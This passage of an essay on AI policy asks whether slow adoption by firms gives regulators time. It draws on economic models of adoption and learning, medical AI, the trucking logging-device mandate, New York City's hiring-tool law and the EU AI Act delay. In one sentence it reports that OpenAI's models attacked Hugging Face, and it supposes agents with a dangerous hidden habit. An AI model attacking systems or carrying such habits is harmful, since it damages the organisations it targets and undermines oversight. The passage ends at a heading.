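In the paper's example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that had adopted would be stuck. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The table applies the formula to two growth rates for the new technology. The firms' choices are based on the paper's illustrative assumption that firms bear only the square root of the damage they cause, so a firm that causes four units of damage bears two.

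| Quiet years so far | Chance of disaster | Best adoption, 2.6% growth | Firms' choice, 2.6% growth | Best adoption, 3.8% growth | Firms' choice, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should start spreading sooner but reach full adoption later. The best time to reach full adoption is after about 43 years at 2.6% growth and about 59 years at 3.8%.

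Faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology. In a sector that can't switch back, damage that grows at 2.6% a year, discounted at 4%, has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

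However, this result is sensitive to the discount rate. At 5% instead of 4%, with everything else unchanged, the faster-growing technology should reach full adoption first, after about 32 years compared with 36. The long initial wait also depends on the two technologies starting out equally good. If the new one were 50% better at the start and grew at 2.6%, about 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately. The conclusion that dangerous sectors should adopt last is much more robust than any particular number of years.

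### Why one tax is not enough

In the model, firms adopt too early because they consider only the damage they would suffer themselves. After 30 years without a disaster, at 2.6% growth, they would have adopted the technology in 92% of sectors, when the best share for society was 29%. They may also adopt it in sectors in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

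A regulator could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected damage that its firms would impose on others:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − g_N)

where γ is the part of the damage that firms bear. But the regulator would have to know δ and γ for every sector. A uniform tax is simpler, but it leaves the order of adoption unchanged. Suppose a media platform would cause five units of damage and bear one, while a factory would cause two and bear one and a half. The platform adopts first at any tax rate, and a tax high enough to stop it would also stop the safer factory. A uniform tax can work only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the riskiest for their own firms.

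Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that, when sectors differ only in their damages, some version of the sandbox is always better than leaving firms unregulated. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

Existing safety rules already slow adoption in dangerous sectors while leaving others freer. For example, a medical regulator may demand evidence before a hospital uses a new device, while an advertising agency faces no such requirement. Regulation therefore causes some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor observe, and a government that relaxed those rules because adoption was slow could lose the extra time they provided.

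Acemoglu and Lensman's model probably makes waiting look too attractive, because it assumes that society learns about the danger even if nobody uses the technology. They chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. Other economists, including Joshua Gans, have studied learning that comes from use.

### Speed limits that respond to evidence

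*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and as time passes. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up, and it can't scale back down. The regulator caps the scale for that period at the level the regulator would choose itself, given what it knows. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

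They prove that such a cap gives society the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it undervalues the harm to others. The firm in their model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand. If even this firm stops below the cap, it has probably learned something bad enough that society would want it to stop too. If it wants to exceed the cap, the regulator can't tell whether it has good news or is ignoring a danger, so the cap should hold.

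They also find that, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would still want to enforce later. Under the others, a firm might expand quickly in the hope that the regulator will back down.

American regulation of self-driving cars is a rough example of slow adoption giving regulators more time. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, state and federal officials gathered evidence and set standards while keeping the threat of revoking a company's licence. Cruise expanded aggressively, had worse safety results than its more cautious rival Waymo and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Regulators could learn from a small number of cars and stop one company before its product was widespread.

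Nobody adjusts the pace of ordinary slow adoption in response to risk. Firms hold back because they lack expertise or expect a better model next year, and neither reason has much to do with whether AI is safe. If integration suddenly became easier, adoption could speed up just as evidence of harm was arriving.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say that AI needs a speed limit now. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face a month later, and a regulator using their method would presumably take the attack into account.

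### Four conditions for gaining time

The arguments in favour of slow adoption depend on four conditions.

| Condition | Effect on usable time | An example where it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The harm grows with use | Slower adoption delays lock-in | Attacks by criminals who already use AI |
| Regulators can learn without mass use | Evidence arrives well before lock-in | Social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause |
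| Early mistakes are reversible | Lock-in happens at a high level of adoption | Language models in secondary schools, which Acemoglu and Lensman think may be impossible to remove |
| Someone uses the time | Rule-making starts early | Federal spending on resilience in the United States |

The first condition is essential, and attacks by criminals fail it, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede.

Whether slow adoption gives regulators enough time depends on when the harm becomes irreversible. In the earlier illustration with slow adoption, regulators had six years to spare if the harm became irreversible when half of firms had adopted. If it became irreversible at 15% instead, the rule would arrive 2.7 years too late, compared with 4.1 years too late with fast adoption.

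The fourth condition is political, and national advantage is one possible motive for meeting it. RAND lists managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, arguing that accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI.

### Testing the conditions on medical AI

AI tools that hospitals buy for diagnosis or prediction meet the conditions fairly well. Their errors harm more patients as more hospitals use them, and regulators can learn about common errors from a few hospitals. If a sepsis tool should catch 80% of cases but catches only a third, as Epic's did, it will catch about seven of the first 20 cases instead of 16. Rare errors take longer to find. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000, regulators would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, and doctors may not realise that the tool caused the harm.

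A hospital can switch off a bad AI tool if it still has staff who can do the work. So far, hospitals seem to have kept their radiologists, who read medical scans and once looked vulnerable to automation. Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. The FDA is using the time to supervise medical devices, and malpractice law and professional codes give doctors further reasons to be careful.

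Doctors' own use of chatbots is much harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Under the logistic formula, that is a rate of about 0.1 a year, and it would take another 20 years for half of doctors to do so. But if the AI Futures Project's figure is right, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions at around the same time. Neither figure is recent, and the questions were different, since a clinical decision covers more than a second opinion. The one-point rise in the first survey could also be chance.

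Narayanan and Kapoor are not very worried about doctors using chatbots, because even an unreliable chatbot can help a doctor catch mistakes. They may be right, but it will be difficult to check. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool can compare its alerts with what happened to the patients, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot on a phone may leave no record at the hospital. Medical device rules probably apply less easily to general-purpose chatbots than to purpose-built tools. Malpractice law gives doctors a reason to double-check a chatbot's answers, but it does nothing for patients who ask a chatbot without seeing a doctor.

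When hospitals are slow to buy AI tools, regulators have more time to deal with those tools, but not necessarily with the chatbots that doctors and patients already use. Regularly surveying doctors and patients about what they use chatbots for would help regulators find out how much time they have.

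## When does slow adoption leave regulators less time?

Slow adoption leaves regulators less time when it delays the evidence of a harm, or governments' willingness to act on it, without delaying the harm itself. Low use can hide a problem, and low adoption figures can make rules look unnecessary. Adoption can also speed up after governments have planned for a slow spread. Progress in frontier AI may also bring some dangers sooner, however little ordinary firms use AI.

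### Learning about harm from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what happens if regulators can learn about a harm only by watching people use AI. People who want to delay AI until its dangers are understood often assume instead that understanding will come with time.

His model has two periods. In the first, a share x of the economy adopts AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, but if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Regulators start with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, their chance of finding out in the first period is x. If they see nothing wrong, the probability falls to

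μ̃ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Suppose regulators start with a 20% probability that a harm is real, and their chance of discovering a real harm in a given year equals x, the share of firms using AI. If 18% of firms use AI, roughly the American figure last winter, a year without a discovery lowers the probability only to 17%. If 90% of firms use it, the probability falls to 2%. If x stayed the same every year, regulators would take 1/x years on average to discover a real harm. That is ten years at 10% adoption and two years at 50%.

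If firms can give AI up again, wide early use is a good way to learn. With full adoption, regulators find out for certain and keep AI in the second period only if it is harmless. With δ as the discount on the second period, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The payoff from adoption is positive when the risk, μ, is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula implies a plus.) If there were nothing to learn, adoption would be worthwhile only when μ was below b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the chance to learn raises the maximum acceptable risk from 25% to 39%.

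If firms can't go back, and regulators would expand AI after a quiet first period, the payoff becomes

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term, the value of learning, is zero when nobody uses AI, because regulators learn nothing, and zero when everybody does, because regulators can no longer act on what they learn. It is highest when half of the economy has adopted AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model supports delay, assume that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many firms use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". The table applies both assumptions to the same numbers and gives lab tests a 50% chance of detecting a real harm in the first period.

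| Chance that AI is harmful | Best early adoption: learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, reversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the risk of irreversible harm is 20%, regulators who rely on laboratory research should keep AI out of the economy for a time, but regulators who can learn only from its use should let more than two thirds of the economy adopt it.

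The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work when a product behaves in the real world much as it did in the test, as with drugs or building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A short trial in schools might show that chatbots make assessment harder and demotivate students, but miss the benefits of personalised teaching over several years. A trial of a new social media algorithm might instead miss harms that appear only once millions of people use it.

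Even so, slow adoption can give regulators who learn from use more time if the harm grows with ordinary use, because it can delay the damage more than the evidence, as in the earlier illustration. Regulators lose time when the damage depends on something else, such as how capable models have become. For example, wide use of agents might reveal a dangerous habit while the agents are still too weak for it to cause more than minor trouble. If few firms run agents, people may not discover the habit until a much stronger model has it.

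Gans assumes that detection depends on the *share* of the economy using AI, which probably makes slow adoption look worse than it is. Many harms show up after a certain number of uses. A small fraction of a large country's hospitals could supply the roughly 30,000 patients in the earlier example of a rare medical error. The share matters more for harms that appear only when a whole market changes, such as falling wages in an occupation.

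Regulators can also learn from other countries, so a country loses less by adopting slowly. But Gans notes that this also gives each country less reason to generate the evidence itself. Regulators can also prepare for harms they haven't identified, for instance by investing in cybersecurity or social insurance. Such preparation makes rapid learning less valuable in Gans's reversible case. With the numbers above, halving the damage from four times the benefit to twice the benefit would reduce the value of learning by two thirds.

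### Low adoption as an argument against rules

When few firms have adopted AI, a lack of visible harm is weak evidence that AI is safe, but people can still use that lack of harm in political arguments. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, had cited several studies that found little effect on American employment and concluded that "the weight of the data does not support the doomer claim."

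The studies are decent evidence that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. But most American firms were not using AI, or were using it only lightly, and employment figures don't show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. Sarma and colleagues also point out that small economic effects could mean either that AI is slow to change the economy or that firms are in the early years of what economists call a productivity J-curve, when they invest in reorganising their work before the gains appear.

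Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, predicted a similar problem for periods when AI progress stalls. Politicians would relax, industry would press for weaker rules, and people who had warned of imminent harm would seem to have raised a false alarm. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it concerns slow progress, not slow adoption. But if a forecast of rapid job losses fails because firms adopt AI slowly, that could discredit warnings in the same way, including warnings about harms unrelated to jobs.

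Officials have cited low adoption too, mostly as a reason to promote AI. New Zealand is the clearest case. In *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment reported that 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, 38% of such firms had no plans to adopt it. The ministry listed uncertainty about regulation among the barriers to adoption and promised a "light-touch" approach based on existing privacy, consumer and human rights law. The law firm Buddle Findlay adds in *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy* that the government plans no AI-specific legislation.

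MBIE treated firms' low use of AI as the problem and uncertainty about the rules as one of the causes. The delay in making rules may do New Zealand little harm, because the country has chosen to concentrate on using AI rather than competing with frontier developers. The rules it lacks would therefore mostly cover firms that deploy AI, and slow adoption does leave time to write many of those. MBIE also said that the government could update existing law "as and when needed", which is reasonable if New Zealand can change its laws quickly.

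Japan's reasons are more mixed. Japan's Cabinet Office, in its *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* of AI, justified the 2025 law by saying that the country was lagging in AI development and use and that many citizens were worried about AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, calls the law a direct response to low adoption and investment, and notes that Japan deliberately left out strict rules and penalties. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, the government leaned towards strong regulation in early 2024 and changed its mind because other major countries were beginning to see strict rules as an obstacle to innovation. The law does let officials investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights, so Japan has not postponed all of the regulatory work.

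In the United States, slow adoption is also an argument for promoting AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan said "limited and slow adoption" was holding back AI's potential, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Clear cases of an official postponing a safety rule because few firms used AI, or because its economic effects were small, are hard to find. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, comes fairly close. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", though he added that the situation could change. But the first of the four reasons Fortune (2025) lists for his optimism was competition between developers, not low use. Fortune (2026) reports that, towards the end of his time in the job, Sacks described AI as a cornerstone of the American economy and attacked efforts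 to slow it for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". He opposed slowing AI both when its economic effects seemed manageable and when they seemed too valuable to lose, so statistics showing small economic effects probably didn't drive his position.

Low adoption hasn't stopped other governments from regulating frontier developers. California enacted its law in autumn 2025, when only about a tenth of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. The European Union has postponed some duties on deployers, but it can already enforce its rules for developers of general-purpose models. Low adoption therefore seems to have a modest political effect, which is stronger on rules for deployers than on those for developers.

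### What if adoption suddenly speeds up?

Regulators also have to guess how quickly adoption will rise during the time it takes them to write a rule. In the earlier slow-adoption illustration, they understood the harm in year 8.5, when 10% of firms were using AI, and had six years to spare. The slow years before that did not help them, because they had not started on the rule. The time they had depended on how long adoption then took to rise from 10% to 50%.

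The table shows what happens if the pace later jumps from b = 0.2 to b = 1, about twice as fast as American firms are adopting AI now. In every case the rule takes effect in year 13.5.

| When adoption speeds up | Half of firms have adopted | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 19.5 | +6.0 years |
| At 20% adoption, in year 12.5 | Year 13.9 | +0.4 years |
| At 10% adoption, in year 8.5 | Year 10.7 | −2.8 years |

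A jump at 10% leaves regulators worse off than steady fast adoption at b = 0.5, which would have made the rule only about seven months late.

Leicht argues that when early chatbots failed, the damage was small because few people depended on them or gave them important data. Once firms have connected AI to their software and staff are used to it, they can adopt a better model much faster, which Leicht calls an "overhang of adoption". The next generation's flaws could then affect many firms at once, with little of the experimental period that limited the damage from early chatbots.

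Agents could add to the jump by making AI cheaper to install. According to Bengio and colleagues, small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers but often lack the technical expertise, computing infrastructure or money to integrate AI. An agent that connects a firm's systems could reduce the need for expertise and money. It would do much less to shorten delays in health care, where AI that matches human diagnosticians in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training.

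Consumers have taken up personal agents quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched competing agents, called Dots, for its more expensive subscriptions in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

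This is weak evidence that firms are about to catch up. Ten million is under 3% of the two countries' population, and someone who sets up an account may never use it again. A person can let an agent book a restaurant without anyone else's approval, while a company has to decide which records the agent may read, who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes. The Census Bureau's figures up to early November show no jump in firms' use of AI.

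Personal agents could still reach firms through their staff. An employee who connects a work email account to an agent gives it access to the company's correspondence, whether or not the company has adopted AI. None of the managers in the Australian infrastructure study reported unapproved agents, but the interviews ended in April 2026, before either Muse or Dots became widely available.

Cloud computing and the other earlier technologies offer little support for a sudden jump in adoption, so the argument for one depends mainly on AI's ability to help firms adopt it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect adoption to accelerate once firms see clear productivity gains, while others think organisations and regulators will need years to adapt however good the technology becomes.

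### If AI speeds up its own development

For some harms, how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI may hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their argument starts from two growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. AI's faster growth has little effect on the total while AI does only a small part of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 100 units of research, growing by 4% a year, and AI does one unit, growing tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and 1,112 after three. Someone watching only the total would see fairly modest growth in the first year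 and a fivefold increase in the third.

If technology advanced faster, governments would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid pandemic, when the FDA met to consider authorising the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a rule that took five years to make would take effect after the equivalent of 50 years of technological change at today's pace.

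AI could also help governments decide faster, but only if officials can use it, and many public agencies are late adopters. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI before progress accelerates. They add that some problems can't wait for better AI advisers. For example, an agreement to share power may be feasible only while nobody knows who will have the most powerful systems.

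There are good reasons to doubt that progress will accelerate this much. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which AI could take a decade or more to go from automating research to far exceeding people at almost everything. New ideas may become harder to find, and progress may depend on chips or data that better software can't quickly provide. Developers might need more automation just to keep up their present pace. Researchers also have to wait for large experiments to finish before they know whether an idea works.

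Forecasters also doubt that AI progress will soon speed up sharply. In a pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, put it at 8%. Their estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts predate Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026, so forecasters might give higher figures now. But even an 8% chance is high enough to plan for if the result could be a catastrophe.

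When the harm occurs also depends partly on ordinary firms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing alone, and that the next generation will likely cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If customers don't buy enough AI to justify that spending, developers may cut it sharply.

Slow adoption would give regulators less extra time than one might expect, because algorithms are improving as well. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes 1.7 years. If weak sales cut the growth in training compute to twofold a year, the same increase would take 2.6 years, delaying the frontier by about 11 months.

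Governments can also make mistakes by acting early. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could favour large companies over start-ups, restrict defensive uses of AI, and prevent innovations that nobody can count. They recommend spending on what is useful at any pace, such as expert staff and the ability to test models, and setting triggers for reconsidering policy, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

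That trigger could arrive with little warning. Anthropic's estimates of the share of its research that Claude led in February and August 2026 imply a logistic rate of at least 7 a year, fast enough to go from 10% to 50% in about four months. American firms are on course to take about four years for the same increase in their use of AI. Two estimates based on ratings by Anthropic's own models are weak evidence, and leading research is not the same as automating it. But if the pace is roughly right, a government that waited for the trigger before drafting a rule would probably still be drafting it when AI was doing most of the research.

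## What happens when safety rules reach the firms that adopt last?

In December 2017 the United States began requiring most long-haul truck drivers to record their working hours with an electronic logging device, which connects to the truck's engine and registers when the truck is moving. Many of the largest carriers had installed such devices years earlier, so the rule mainly affected small carriers, which had put off adopting them. Drivers at small carriers then broke the limits on working hours less often, but they drove less safely, and their crashes did not fall.

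Nobody has studied an AI rule for ordinary firms this closely, partly because governments keep postponing such rules. New York City has enforced a law on AI hiring tools since 2023, but few employers visibly comply. The European Union and Colorado have delayed their main rules for organizations that use AI.

### How long the trucking rule took

American law has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), they could drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and then had to take 10 hours off. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that some people called them comic books. In surveys, 40% to 75% of drivers admitted breaking the limits, depending on how a violation was defined.

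Federal standards for electronic recorders date from 1988, but carriers did not have to use the devices. In April 2010 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, issued a rule requiring them only at carriers with serious records of violations, which it expected to number about 2,800 in the first year. In February 2011 it proposed extending the requirement to most of the industry. That August a federal court struck down the 2010 rule because the agency had not addressed the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers.

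Congress ordered a general mandate in 2012. The agency published the final rule in December 2015, gave carriers two years to comply and began strict enforcement in April 2018, seven years after it first proposed covering most of the industry. The earlier illustration used five years of rule-making.

In its final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), FMCSA forecast 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. It valued the safety benefits at $579 million a year, less than a third of the rule's annual cost of $1.85 billion. The total benefits exceeded the costs only because the agency also expected the rule to save the industry about $2.5 billion a year in paperwork.

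Small carriers objected to the mandate. Weeks before it took effect, DiGiacomo (2017), speaking for an association of more than 8,000 of them, told a congressional committee that the devices would not do much for safety.

### Fewer hours, faster driving

The mandate was a natural experiment because it took effect on the same day for carriers that already had the devices and carriers that did not. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used it in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* to study how the devices affected small carriers. Their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

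Eight large carriers that had installed the devices long before served as the comparison group. Bad weather or a busy freight market should affect both groups, so a change that appears only among small carriers is more likely to come from the mandate. The researchers gave the simple before-and-after changes in an early account of their work, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

| | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
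|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Fell | Hardly changed |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | Similar rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

In the published study, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate and 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding or following too closely. The raw increase in unsafe driving was larger than 26%, presumably because some of it had other causes.

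The rise in crashes is much less certain than the changes in violations. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reports that a 2019 version of the study found no measurable effect on crashes. In the published paper, Scott and colleagues conclude that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers and may have increased. Balthrop was less cautious, telling Heavy Duty Trucking that small carriers' accidents had "increased relative to large asset-based carriers". The Congressional Research Service thought in March 2020 that it was too early to tell.

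The fact that crashes did not fall is also weaker evidence against the mandate than it seems. Truck crashes killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the 26 deaths the agency hoped to prevent were about 0.5% of the total. Even if the forecast was right, less than nine months of data after the mandate could hardly have shown such a small improvement. But because the expected benefit was so small, the mandate could have done more harm than good if it caused even a fraction of the 11.6% rise in owner-operators' crashes.

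The likely mechanism is what criminologists call *offence displacement*, in which people who can no longer get away with one offence commit another. The device makes it harder to drive too long, but it does not prevent speeding. Trucking companies typically pay long-haul drivers by the mile or by the load. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, but logged only 11 hours. With an accurate log, the driver must cover the same distance in 11 hours to earn the same money, which means averaging more than 65 miles an hour.

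Large carriers could adjust more easily. Many keep spare trailers at their customers' warehouses, so a driver can drop off one trailer and leave with a full one. A small carrier's driver usually has to wait while warehouse staff load or unload the truck, and the wait counts toward the 14-hour limit. The researchers therefore suggested more flexible limits on hours, which would help small carriers most.

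Regulators could not have learned all this by watching the early adopters. Several studies before the mandate found that fleets that installed the devices voluntarily had fewer crashes. But those fleets had chosen the devices, and bigger carriers tend to be safer anyway. Among 1,365 mostly large carriers in the National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024), a doubling in size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck. This is only a correlation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a device will have the same effect for a driver with one truck as for a company with thousands.

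Limiting trucks' speed might have reduced the displacement. However, the U.S. Department of Transportation lists withdrawing a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles among its recent achievements. It argues that trucks are a hazard when they have to travel more slowly than the traffic around them.

### Who checked the devices?

The agency let vendors certify their own devices and did not require them to use its published test procedures. In November 2017 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association asked for a five-year exemption for small carriers with good safety records, partly so that the agency could check the devices. The association said in a filing, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, that none of the 193 devices on the official list had been independently validated.

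Testing the listed devices would have been an efficient use of inspectors' time. The limits on hours apply to about 540,000 carriers, or 2,800 for every device, so a single failed test could have kept thousands of small firms from buying a bad one.

The agency has since had to remove many devices from the list. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). In November 2026 it announced the removal of 133 at once, the most ever, according to Lockridge's *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (2026), though FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives a lower count. The increase could mean more fraud or only that the agency has started looking harder.

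Some of the alleged fraud is blatant. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports sworn statements by drivers at one fleet that its device came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. Roadside inspectors find this hard to detect because an altered log looks like any other. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports that dozens of listed devices may run on the same software, so removing one device can leave the same flaw or cheat in use under another brand name.

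In November the American Trucking Associations, which represents large carriers, published a plan for better certification and stronger enforcement. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) adds that fleets cited for tampering have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a forthcoming report by an alliance of safety inspectors. Fleets that falsify their logs may also neglect their brakes, so this doesn't show that tampering causes crashes.

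The two trade associations still disagree about the mandate. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* reports that the large carriers want to keep it, while the owner-operators say it costs more than it is worth. Both positions fit the groups' interests, because large carriers had already paid for the devices and the mandate made their smaller rivals pay too.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

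The trucking mandate forced firms to adopt a technology, whereas AI rules for deployers apply to firms that have chosen to adopt one, so those firms can also respond by dropping the tool, hiding it or deciding that the rule doesn't cover them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how easily an employer can decide that a rule doesn't apply to it. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city has had to commission an independent audit of the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it. An employer can conclude that its tool merely advises recruiters and is therefore exempt, and outsiders can't easily check.

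For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used the kind of tool it covers and others may have judged theirs to be outside its scope. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is complying, which is the problem the paper is named after.

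The city did little to check whether firms were complying. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible department received only two complaints in the law's first two years. Candidates can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

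A purely self-interested employer will comply if

chance of being caught × total fine > cost of complying

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days could cost an employer up to $44,000. If an audit costs $10,000 (an invented figure), commissioning one makes financial sense when the chance of getting caught is above 23%. There were two complaints in two years, so the real chance must have been far lower.

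Truck drivers were much more likely to meet an inspector. There were four million inspections in 20 months for about 3.4 million drivers, or roughly one per driver every year and a half. Even so, about 6% of inspections of owner-operators under strict enforcement found an intentional hours violation, and the researchers thought the remaining violations were probably due to infrequent checks. An AI regulator has no equivalent of the roadside, where officers can stop any passing driver and check the log.

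### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive duties for deployers, but most of them do not apply yet. They concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The firm must also report serious incidents and tell workers before using such a system on them.

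These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The other high-risk duties, mainly for AI built into products such as machinery, will start in August 2028. The EU left the main transparency rules in place, so from August 2026 banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

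The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Most high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years later, which is nearly as long as the trucking rule took. That start date could move again.

In the formula for usable time, every month of postponement is lost unless regulators use it to write a better rule. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they have not. She argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time," and she considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive.

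If the share of EU firms using AI keeps growing at its recent rate, it will rise from about 30% at the original deadline to about 46% at the new one. The delay will not affect most of these firms, because they will not use AI for anything high-risk. But any firm that installs a hiring or credit tool before December 2027 will build its procedures around the tool before it learns what the law requires.

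### Colorado's replacement

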